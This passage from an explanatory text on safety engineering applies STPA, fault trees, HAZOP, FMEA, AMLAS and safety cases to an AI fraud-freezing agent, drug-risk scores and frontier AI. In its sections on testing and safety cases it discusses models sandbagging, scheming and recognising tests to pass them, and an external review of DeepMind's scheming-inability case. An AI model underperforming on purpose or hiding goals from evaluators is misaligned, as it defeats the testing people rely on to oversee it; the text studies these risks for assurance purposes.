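Suppose the agent freezes 2,000 accounts a day and each review takes 6 minutes. The reviews take 200 hours a day, so the bank needs 25 analysts working 8 hours each. It has only ten, who clear 800 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 1,200 a day. After ten days, 12,000 customers are waiting, and a customer who joins the end of the queue will wait 15 days.

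Ten analysts were enough when the agent froze 800 accounts a day. Then another team updated the agent to catch more fraud. Management didn't notice the effect on the analysts because its weekly report gave the average length of a review, which was still 6 minutes. The engineers can now write out the full scenario:

> An update raises the number of freezes from 800 to 2,000 a day. Management keeps ten analysts because its reports do not include the number of cases waiting. The analysts fall behind, and the student's case waits past the deadline [UCA-7]. Her account stays frozen without good reason [H-1] and without a decision by a person [H-4], and she loses the flat [L-1].

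Every analyst in this scenario works at the expected speed, and the software does what its programmers intended.

The bank might try to comply with its oversight policy by giving the analysts a better screen, with clearer explanations and a larger release button. This would do nothing about the backlog unless it shortened the reviews or reduced the number of freezes. To keep up, the bank has to satisfy

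analysts × minutes each spends reviewing ≥ freezes × minutes per review

Ten analysts have 4,800 minutes a day between them, or 2.4 minutes for each of 2,000 freezes. If a new screen gathered the evidence automatically and cut each review to 4 minutes, the bank would still need 17 analysts. It could push the analysts to finish in 2.4 minutes, but they might then approve freezes without reading the cases. It could also make the agent freeze accounts less readily, but more theft would then succeed. Otherwise, it has to hire more analysts. The policy of effective human oversight therefore leads to a staffing requirement that programmers can't meet on their own.

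Even 25 analysts are too few in practice, because they take breaks, attend training and fall ill. If each spends six and a half hours a day on reviews, the bank needs 31. It also needs some to spare, because fraud does not arrive at an even rate.

### Writing requirements that someone can check

An engineer might write "Wrongly frozen accounts should be released promptly after appropriate review," but this sentence has several faults as a requirement. NASA's checklist for requirement writers reserves "shall" for requirements and uses "should" for goals, so the sentence expresses only a goal. It also omits who has to release the account. "Promptly" sets no time limit, and "appropriate" is on NASA's list of unverifiable words. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) also classes "as appropriate" as an escape clause, and the same phrase qualifies the list of overseers' abilities in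 Article 14 of the AI Act.

"Wrongly frozen" is a less obvious problem. Nobody knows which freezes are wrong until an analyst has looked at them, so nobody can act on a duty that applies only to the wrong ones. The requirement has to cover every freeze:

> When the agent freezes an account, the fraud department shall record within 24 hours an analyst's decision to keep or lift the freeze, for at least 99% of freezes in each calendar month.

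This requirement has an actor (the fraud department), a condition (the agent freezes an account) and a measurable threshold (24 hours and 99%). LSU's *Writing Requirements* (2022), a teaching module on space systems, similarly has students state who is responsible, what they shall do, how well, and under what constraints. A testable requirement also needs a method of checking, and NASA lists test, demonstration, inspection and analysis as methods. Here an auditor can inspect the log, which records when each freeze began and when an analyst decided.

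The threshold is 99% because INCOSE advises against absolutes such as "always" and "100%". But at 2,000 freezes a day, the remaining 1% is about 600 customers a month, so the bank also needs a requirement for what happens to them.

The 24-hour figure doesn't come from the method. Where the handbook would write "TBD", NASA prefers a best estimate, marked as unresolved, with a named person who must settle it by a stated date. NASA also suggests asking what the worst outcome would be if a tolerance were doubled or tripled. For the student, 48 hours might mean the landlord gives the flat to someone else.

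With this requirement as R-1, the engineers write others to deal with the loss scenarios:

| | Requirement | How to check it | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-2 | When a customer explains a payment to the call centre, the case software shall show the explanation to the analysts within 5 minutes | Test with sample calls | Late feedback |
| R-3 | The case software shall list frozen accounts in order of the time left before the deadline | Test with sample cases | Faulty decision rule |
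| R-4 | When an analyst releases an account, the payment software shall accept payments from it within 1 minute | Test | Command not carried out |
| R-5 | The analyst shall open the customer's explanation, if there is one, before recording a decision | Inspect the log | Wrong process model |
| R-6 | For each day, the head of fraud operations shall schedule at least as many hours of review as the forecast number of freezes multiplied by last month's average review time | Analyse the rota and forecast | Backlog |
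| R-7 | When 24 hours pass without a decision, the payment software shall allow purchases of up to €50 a day from the frozen account | Test | All of them |

R-5 is the weakest requirement, because an analyst can open an explanation without reading it. The bank could also slip known mistaken freezes into the analysts' queue and count how many they release. That would test their judgement, though it would take some of their time.

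A requirement also has to be feasible for whoever must meet it. The engineers therefore assign the deadline in R-1 to the department, because an analyst with 200 cases can't hire more staff. Assigning it to her would make her answerable for a rota that management sets.

R-6 can end up in no document at all. NASA tells engineers to keep staff tasks out of product requirements, since a sentence that begins "The operator shall" usually describes operations, not the product. That rule makes sense for a component such as a valve. INCOSE's definition lets a requirement apply to an organisation, a supplier or an operator as well as to a product. If the bank's engineers follow NASA's rule, they have to put R-5 and R-6 in a second document and make sure that a manager with a budget signs it, because otherwise the software could pass every test while the bank still had ten analysts.

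Both organisations also prefer positive wording, but inverting an unsafe control action often produces a "must not". For example, Thomas's constraint for the train doors is that the controller must not open them while the train is moving. An engineer can usually reword such a constraint positively, in this case by requiring the controller to keep the doors closed while the train is moving.

### From the loss to the test and back

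*Traceability* means keeping recorded links from each requirement back to the loss it prevents and forward to its test. The trace for R-1 is:

L-1 (hardship) → H-4 (no decision by the deadline) → SC-4a (no freeze past the deadline without one) → UCA-7 (late release) → backlog scenario → R-1 (decision within 24 hours) → monthly check of the log

The engineers also record that R-1 depends on R-6, and that R-6 depends on the forecast and the measured review time. If another update raises the number of freezes to 3,000 a day, anyone can follow these links and find that the bank now needs 300 hours of review a day, or at least 38 analysts. If a manager wants to save money by dropping R-6, they can follow the links in the other direction and see that customers may be unable to pay their rent as a result.

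Companies can tie these records to reviews they already hold. *STPA and Requirement Decomposition for Assurance* (King, Van Orden and Waters, 2026) describes a schedule used at the defence company Northrop Grumman. Engineers present the hazards and control structure at the system requirements review, and the unsafe control actions at the preliminary design review, where the results can still change the architecture. At the final audits they must show the links from hazard to requirement to test.

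A complete trace shows how the engineers reasoned, but not that they considered every scenario. If they missed one, the student may still lose her flat even if every link in the record is correct.

### The same account in a fault tree

Engineers had other ways to find hazards long before STPA, and many still use them. Bell Laboratories developed *fault tree analysis* in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. Engineers start from one undesirable event, called the top event, and work down to its causes. They join causes with AND if all of them have to occur and with OR if any one is enough. A *cut set* is a set of basic events that is sufficient to cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any event would make it insufficient.

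For the bank, the top event could be that a wrongly frozen account is still frozen after 24 hours. This requires a mistaken freeze AND at least one of three other events: no analyst reviews the case in time, OR the analyst wrongly confirms the freeze, OR the payment software fails to release the account. The tree has three minimal cut sets, each pairing the mistaken freeze with one of the other events.

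Suppose 10% of freezes are mistaken, and the other three events have probabilities of 1%, 5% and 0.1%. If all of these are independent, the chance of the top event is

0.10 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.999) ≈ 0.006

or about 12 customers a day out of 2,000. This is a useful figure that STPA does not provide. But with ten analysts, at least 60% of cases miss the deadline, not 1%, and the same formula gives about 124 customers a day. The events aren't independent either, because an update that makes the agent freeze more innocent customers also lengthens the queue. Thomas gives the example of the two rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger's booster, which engineers had treated as a part and its backup. Cold weather affected both.

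Thomas, who later co-wrote the STPA handbook, also objects that fault trees give engineers little help in finding the events to put in the boxes, and no rule for when to stop. In practice the trees often end at a box labelled "software failure" or at a human mistake, which is where an explanation is most needed. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, workers reported a successful pressure test when oil was already seeping into the well. They had followed their procedures, but earlier tests had clogged a pipe and made a key instrument reading meaningless. A box labelled "workers misread test" would leave all of this out. The bank's box "no analyst reviews the case in time" could also leave out the staffing problem. A thoughtful engineer would ask why and keep going until she reached the rota, but the method doesn't require her to.

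### HAZOP guide words

Engineers in the chemical industry developed HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Analysis) in the 1970s. A team of specialists divides the system into parts called nodes and combines each node's attributes, such as flow or temperature, with a list of guide words. The usual ones include "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "other than" and "early". Each combination suggests a deviation from the intended design, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and remedies.

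For the bank, one node could be the queue of cases. "More cases" leads the team to the backlog, "part of the case file" suggests that the customer's explanation is missing, and "late release" is the same as UCA-7. On this example, a HAZOP team could find most of what the STPA team found, as long as it treated the queue as a node and included someone who knew the rota. A team that took its nodes from a diagram of the software would have no reason to discuss staffing. A control structure makes that omission easier to notice because it has to show someone above the analysts.

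*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to systems with learned components, using the example of an underwater robot that has to find its dock. It applies the guide words at three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the inside of the model. Some words need new meanings. For a chemical engineer, "less" might mean too little water, but here it means too little data. At the bank, "less training data" might point to the small number of students abroad among the agent's examples, which would help explain why it froze the student's account. The STPA analysis above did not reach this cause because it stopped at why her release was late.

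### FMEA and its risk score

FMEA (Failure Mode and Effects Analysis) dates from American weapons programmes of the 1940s. A team lists the parts of a system or the steps of a process, and writes down how each can fail, why, and with what effect. In the usual version it scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiplies the scores:

Risk Priority Number (RPN) = severity × occurrence × detection

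A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect, which is easy to get backwards. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, which would give failures that are easier to detect a worse score.

Suppose the bank's team scores two effects of a mistaken freeze:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
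|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer misses a rent payment | 7 | 5 | 4 | 140 |
| A customer cannot buy vital medicine | 10 | 7 | 2 | 140 |

The second failure is worse and more frequent, but it gets the same RPN because customers phone the bank at once. A team that ranks failures by RPN would treat the two as equally urgent, and would fix neither if it acts only on scores above 150. Quick detection also helps little here unless the bank can get the customer her medicine in time.

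The fault lies in multiplying the scores, because they are *ordinal*, which means they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the odd results. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, and the highest after 1,000 is 900. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 has an RPN of 192, and so does one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point takes the first to 256 but the second only to 216.

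Industry has partly accepted the criticism. AIAG (2008), an American car industry group, suggested that teams not use the RPN as their main measure of risk. Many teams already gave attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, which would have picked out the medicine case. In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart replaced the RPN with a table of priorities that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection (Quality Digest, 2020). SAE International (2021) introduced the same approach in its FMEA standard.

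The 2019 handbook also bars factories from giving human inspection a detection score better than 6, however careful the inspector. The rule is for manufacturing, but anyone who relies on human review of an AI system's decisions could reasonably assume a similar limit.

Better scoring does not help with a failure that the team never lists. FMEA starts from single failures, so it can miss the backlog scenario, in which no analyst or program fails. It can also miss simpler failures. Shebl and colleagues had teams at two English hospitals analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Neither team listed a missed dose as a possible failure, although 7 of the 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' records were missed doses. An STPA team would have had to consider what happens when a nurse does not give the drug, because failing to provide a control action is the first of the four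 types of unsafe control action. The study did not test whether such a team would have done better.

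## Testing a learned model and arguing that the policy is met

The bank's requirements R-1 to R-7 apply to its analysts, managers and ordinary software. The agent that decides which accounts to freeze also needs requirements, but these are harder to write because the agent is a learned model with no full written specification. Learning also involves chance, whereas classical software is essentially deterministic, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and others.

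The bank's engineers can require the agent to freeze an account only when there is good reason to suspect fraud, but they can't check this by reading the model's weights. They have to restate the rule as requirements on how often the model errs (performance), how well it handles inputs unlike its training data (robustness), and which data are used for training and testing.

### How AMLAS restates a requirement

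*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method developed at the University of York. It is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. One of its examples is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

In the first step, scoping, engineers decide which of the car's safety requirements the model has to meet. In the example, the object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres from it. If a conventional sensor can also detect them, the engineers may set a less strict requirement for the model. If a human is supposed to step in when the model fails, the engineers have to allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much. AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk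 as an input, so someone must already have decided it.

Next, the engineers write requirements for the model itself. An object detector receives an image and draws a bounding box around each person it finds. "Correct position" therefore becomes a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues refine this into performance requirements, such as locating a person to within 5 pixels and detecting anyone in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. To be robust, the model must also perform across the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose. To validate these requirements, experts review them, or engineers simulate a car whose detector meets them exactly.

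In the data stage, engineers specify that the images should come from a camera mounted where the car's camera will be (relevance), cover all the expected conditions (completeness), have correct labels (accuracy) and include enough of each kind of case (balance). Completeness quickly becomes difficult. For a system that reads 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations, and engineers have to justify any gaps. Balance is easy to overlook. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. The way labels are chosen also affects performance. In a study of eye disease, the same model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists agreed on each label through discussion instead of by majority vote.

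In the learning stage, developers train several candidate models, test them on data held back from training, and log the reasons for their choices. Five candidates might all meet the minimum accuracy for every type of object, but each might do best on a different type, so the developers have to decide which errors to accept.

A separate team then verifies the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen, and looks for realistic ways to make it fail. The data stays secret because developers who know about a particular failure can train it away without fixing the wider weakness behind it. The team may also use mathematical proof, for instance to show that small changes to an image never alter the model's answer. But knowing that the model tolerates a change of 0.06 in each pixel value is of little help in predicting how it will perform in rain.

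Finally, engineers install the model in the car, test the two together, and monitor whether their assumptions still hold. If they assumed daylight, the car has to measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark. At every stage, they also fill in part of a reusable template for the safety argument.

### What the restatement loses

The restated requirements are easier to test, but they do not mean quite the same as the original. The limit on box size applies only to the boxes a model produces, so a model can miss a pedestrian without violating it. The accuracy requirement may not prevent this either. If accuracy is the share of images the model gets right, and 5% of the images contain a person, a model that never reports anyone scores 0.95 and meets the requirement. If accuracy is the share of people detected, the requirement allows the model to miss seven in every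 hundred. The 5-pixel limit also allows a larger physical error at a distance, because 5 pixels cover five times as much width at 50 metres as at 10.

Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what the explicit requirements capture. Engineers have to decide in advance what counts as "close to the crossing", whereas a human driver can work it out and answer for the decision. A single score also doesn't show how serious each error is. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph, but both count as one mistake.

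The rest of the car can make up for some of the model's errors. In one of the AMLAS examples, the detector is 80% accurate on a single image, so the car uses the majority result from several consecutive images. If the errors were unrelated, the majority of five images would be right about 94% of the time. But a man in a dark coat at dusk will probably be hard to see in all five, and then using five images is little better than using one.

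The bank's engineers face a similar loss. Hazard H-1 is an account that stays frozen although the evidence gives no good reason to suspect fraud. They might restate this as a requirement that the agent must freeze the accounts of fewer than one in 1,000 honest customers in any month, and test it on the records of customers whom investigators have confirmed as honest. But those records don't show whether the evidence justified a freeze. The test counts a failure when the agent reasonably freezes the account of an honest customer whose payments looked exactly like a theft, but not when it freezes a thief's account because of his foreign surname. The threshold also sounds stricter than it is, since a bank with six million honest customers could meet it while wrongly freezing the accounts of almost 200 of them a day.

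### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the testers run the agent on one month's records for each of *n* honest customers, and it freezes none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, it has a 1 − *p* chance of passing each trial, and a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all of them if the trials are independent. For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the testers need this chance to be no more than 5%:

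(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works for small *p* because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For a rate of one in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 trials without a failure.

"95% confidence" means that if the agent's true failure rate were one in 1,000 or worse, it would have at most a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 trials. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below one in 1,000. If a company tested 20 models, each with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000, it could expect one of them to pass by luck.

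The test can also reject a model that meets the requirement. A model that fails on average once in 3,000 trials fails a third as often as the requirement allows, but has only a 37% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about once in 28,000 trials. The testers could decide in advance to allow one failure, but they would then need about 4,740 trials for the same confidence.

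Aviation has much stricter targets. Regulators expect any catastrophic failure condition in a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, which is more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Aircraft engineers therefore rely on other evidence, such as the measured failure rates of parts, backups that fail for unrelated reasons, and strict rules for developing software. Much of this evidence is hard to obtain for a learned model, which has no separate parts to measure and may make the same mistakes as its backup.

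### When the calculation stops applying

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same mix of cases as real use, and that the tested model is the one people will use.

Trials are often less independent than they look. A tester with 3,000 images from 30 video clips may have little more than 30 independent trials, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will often miss her in the next. Thirty independent trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

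A representative sample can contain very few of the people most at risk. If one honest customer in 500 is a student abroad, a sample of 2,995 will contain about six. Even if the agent freezes none of them, the testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate for students abroad is below 39%. They could include more of these students, as an AMLAS verification team would when looking for weaknesses, but the sample would no longer match real use. The bank therefore needs one sample for estimating the overall rate and others for difficult groups.

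Real use also changes, because thieves notice which payments lead to a freeze and try others. If the bank then retrains the agent to catch the new thefts, the agent may start freezing the accounts of honest customers it used to leave alone. Strictly, the count of trials goes back to zero after every update. Running the old cases again shows whether the update has broken something that used to work, but developers may have tuned the new model to those cases. A bank that updates its agent every week would need 2,995 new cases a week to keep making the same claim.

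Extra trials won't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*. A model that does this to hide a dangerous ability will pass the 3,000th trial as easily as the first. Testers can make trials harder to recognise by running the model on live cases while the existing system still makes the decisions, which Hawkins and colleagues call shadow deployment. This would work well for the bank's agent, which reads payment records. It is less useful for checking whether a general-purpose model would help with a cyberattack, because testers can't wait for real attackers to ask.

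### Joining the pieces in a safety case

Test results alone therefore cannot show that the bank has met its oversight policy. Someone has to explain why these results, together with the staffing rota, the payment software and the monitoring, are enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear regulation adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries followed.

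A safety case has three kinds of content. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the analysts review freezes on time". *Evidence* is a test result, log or other record. An *argument* explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim. Writers most often leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which evidence supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. Engineers often draw the whole case as a diagram, in a format such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

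STPA can supply much of the structure. The losses give the top claims, the hazards divide them into smaller ones, and the loss scenarios show what the evidence has to rule out. An extract from the bank's safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim 1 | For personal accounts, with the current version of the agent and no more than 2,000 freezes a day, the risk that a freeze causes serious hardship [L-1] is acceptably low |
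| Argument | The analysis found three hazards that can lead to L-1: H-1, H-3 and H-4. Claims 1.1 to 1.3 state that the bank controls each of them |
| Claim 1.3 | Freezes rarely pass the 24-hour deadline without an informed decision by a person [H-4], and customers can still buy essentials when they do |
| Argument | The analysis found five ways in which this could go wrong. R-2 to R-6 each address one of them, and R-7 limits the harm if they fail |
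| Evidence | Three months of logs, with 99.4% of decisions on time; the rota and forecasts; tests of the case and payment software |
| Remaining doubt | Analysts may decide without reading the case. When the bank slipped 50 known mistakes into the queue, they released 46 |
| Expires | When the agent changes or freezes exceed 2,000 a day |

A reader who disagrees with the argument can now identify the part they dispute. For example, the analysts wrongly confirmed 4 of the 50 planted freezes, or 8%, and a regulator may think this is too many to support a claim about informed decisions. The argument for Claim 1 also depends on whether the analysis found every important hazard. Mylius (2025) argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that developers cannot have high confidence in a safety case without a systematic search for hazards, and that the published frameworks of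 leading AI companies mention workshops and expert discussions but no such method. A systematic search makes it less likely that a hazard is missed, but it can still miss some.

### Recent proposals for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models write safety cases with four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case holds. For models of that time, a developer could argue that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This argument weakens as models become more capable, and a developer then has to argue that its safeguards work.

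*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, published in January 2026, reviews 112 studies and offers templates for four common situations. The first two templates are for systems whose abilities developers discover only through testing and systems that keep changing. The third is for tasks with no agreed right answer, where a developer argues that the system is no worse than what it replaces. The fourth is for systems that have to meet several numerical thresholds, which may conflict. The review also found that writers often claim a system is no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is. Many do not say how independent or recent their evidence must be, and at most a tenth of the studies connect claims to monitoring after release.

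The paper's own case study draws a stronger conclusion than its evidence supports. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with a language model. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a human paired with the model 2.8%. The paper concludes that the new process is no worse and perhaps slightly better. But if these are percentages of tenders, the difference is less than one tender in 200, far too small to distinguish from chance. The case accepts an increase in inconsistency of up to 5 percentage points, so the model could have raised the rate from 3% to 8% and still passed. Agreement is also weak evidence of quality, because a model that shared the human reviewer's prejudices would agree with that reviewer more often. The template did make these weaknesses easier to find, because it required a stated baseline and threshold.

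Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance at York, object that most AI safety cases start too late, after developers have finished a model. The developers then test it and argue that they found nothing too dangerous. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want the argument for an AI model to cover training, release and monitoring until the developer retires it. Scheming is a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Some research suggests that a training method cut it from over 10% to under 1%, and they think this result could support a claim about reduced risk. It would be useful evidence, but the percentages come from tests, and a model that had learned to recognise those tests could produce the same fall.

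### The Nimrod safety case

The main criticism of safety cases is that people write them to confirm what they already believe. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Helmand, Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression.

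The Nimrod already had a safety case, which took nearly four years to produce, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. But those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and the work became a "tick-box" exercise (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

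That assumption is an informal version of the argument from a test without failures, and it fails for the same reasons. The record came from a younger aircraft in lighter use. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. He adds that the RAF used the Nimrods much more heavily from the late 1990s and that maintenance problems grew as the aircraft aged.

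The ministry had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base took part, and very few there knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although nobody had properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Their writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and argued that a system was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be. Auditors checked the process and not the substance. He also warned about GSN diagrams, some yards long, because a complicated picture can give false comfort.

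An AI developer faces similar temptations, because it has usually spent a great deal on a model before anyone writes the safety case, and a competitor may be about to release its own. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This fairly describes good practice, but the Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to work this way.

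### Remedies

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short, and give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would not start by assuming safety. Two York specialists had advised the inquiry that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and show where further work is needed. Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in *Nimrod Review*, a statement that December, that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. However, Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry rejected risk cases.

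Writing the case in-house makes the authors more likely to know the system, but does little to reduce their wish to see it approved. Another remedy is to have outsiders attack the argument. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried this on an argument Google DeepMind had published about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, an approach Leveson recommends to counter the bias of those who write the case.

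DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that tests suggest Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm without stealth and found the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012, falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike case still shows that a single change by someone with privileged access can do severe harm. It is weaker evidence about a scheming model, which would have to cause the damage on purpose and might have to get past people looking for sabotage.

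On the second step, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model does badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. It also had not said which teams would use the model or who would oversee it, although "internal deployment" at Google could involve about 185,000 employees. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask for a control structure like the one in STPA, which would have to show which teams use the model and who oversees it.

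They also wrote *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the safety case is not good enough. One counter-case is that tests of a finished model can't justify releasing it without evidence about how the developer built it and how the organisation manages risk. A counter-case is harder to dismiss than a list of comments, because the developer has to find a fault in its reasoning or evidence. The bank could do the same by asking someone outside the fraud department to argue that customers will still lose their homes.

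This review is only one trial of the method. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research, and the reviewers judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision. They also saw little beyond the published papers, so some of the documents they found missing may exist inside the company. The review took about four person-months, which costs little compared with training a frontier model but is slow for a company that updates its models every few weeks.

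Barrett and colleagues had no authority over the model's release. In STPA's terms, their findings were feedback, not a control action. For a review to prevent a loss, someone who receives it must be able to delay the release, and the developer or a regulator must choose that person before the review begins.

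## What happened when the method was applied to machine learning systems

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) observed in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that, outside fields such as self-driving cars, researchers have mostly discussed how hazard analysis might help with machine learning rather than carrying it out. Teams that did carry out an analysis usually stopped after listing unsafe control actions. A few went on to write rules for the software, and one ran hundreds of thousands of simulated tests.

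### A score for drug misuse

American states run prescription drug monitoring programmes to limit addiction and overdoses. In most states, doctors and pharmacists have to check a patient's risk of misusing drugs when they write or fill certain prescriptions. Jatho and colleagues found that 27 of the 51 programmes, counting the District of Columbia's, relied on a machine learning score, often from the same company. They applied STPA to a programme of this kind, first in *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022) and then in their longer 2023 paper.

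The team was five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. They had no access to the score or its data, so they worked from user manuals, pharmacy procedures, legal documents and other researchers' attempts to rebuild the model. They started with over thirty losses and merged them into five groups: death, injury or disability; unequal benefits and harms; social and economic injury; worse healthcare; and crime or unsafe treatment that patients turn to in desperation. They then identified 11 hazards and seven main control loops. They analysed two of these loops, patient care and decisions about data, and found 13 unsafe control actions.

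One row of their results covers the score itself. If the score is too high, the row lists six possible hazards, including a doctor who prescribes too little, a doctor who drops the patient, and a patient who gives up on the medical system. One path from the row to a loss is:

Score too high → doctor prescribes too little (hazard 2) → patient's pain goes untreated (a loss in the first group)

For example, Jatho and colleagues note that how a patient pays affects the score, so a poor patient may get a higher one. Her doctor also has to think about the combined scores of all his patients, and may refuse her an effective drug to protect his own record. She might then buy it illegally, with no doctor or pharmacist checking the dose.

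This row gives an engineer a starting point, but someone would still have to decide how high is too high, for which patients, and how often the score may be wrong. Some other rows are much less useful. For three decisions (what the model should optimise, which dataset to use and which features to include), the table lists ten of the 11 hazards as possible results of making the decision. Developers have to make these decisions, and the table doesn't give the context in which making one would be unsafe, so nobody can invert the entry into a constraint.

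### Rediscovering a known problem

States adopted the scores to reduce addiction and overdoses, but developers had optimised the model to reduce drug diversion, which is the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs. Jatho and colleagues warn that the two goals may conflict, because a patient who loses a prescription may turn to something more dangerous. Nationally, diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted the programmes, while overdose deaths rose. These trends fit the warning but do not prove it, because overdose deaths also depend on other factors, such as which drugs are sold on the street.

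Jatho and colleagues present this mismatch as a success for STPA because it came up in the first steps of the analysis, whereas earlier researchers had needed a lot of work to find it. But the team drew on published research about these scores and may have already known about the mismatch, so their analysis cannot show that STPA would have led them to it without that knowledge. They also suggest that STPA could have exposed the fault in the hospital program that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. They may be right, but this too is reasoning backwards from a known fault. A better test would give the original documents to analysts who had not seen the criticism, and compare the problems they listed with what later went wrong.

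The team also took its error figures from elsewhere, using tests that Kilby, an economist, had run on models built on similar data and features. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true positives, meaning patients who needed the help that the score is supposed to direct to them. These true positives made up 37% of all patients who needed that help. Out of 100,000 patients, such a model would flag 1,000, about 110 of whom would need help. It would miss roughly 190 of the 300 or so patients who needed it.

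By one measure this is a good model, because a patient it flags is 37 times as likely to need help as a patient picked at random. Analysts using STPA also ask what happens to the other 890 people it flags. Most of them may come to little harm if the score only prompts a conversation, but the same error rate could be unacceptable if doctors respond by cutting off painkillers.

### Face recognition in police work

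Four of the same researchers and one other then analysed a system that police use to compare a suspect's photo with a database of faces. Again they had no access to the police version, and relied on patents, company descriptions, government testimony and public documentation. They listed four losses to society, such as loss of justice, and five to individuals, such as physical harm or a job lost through a wrongful arrest. From these they derived 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions.

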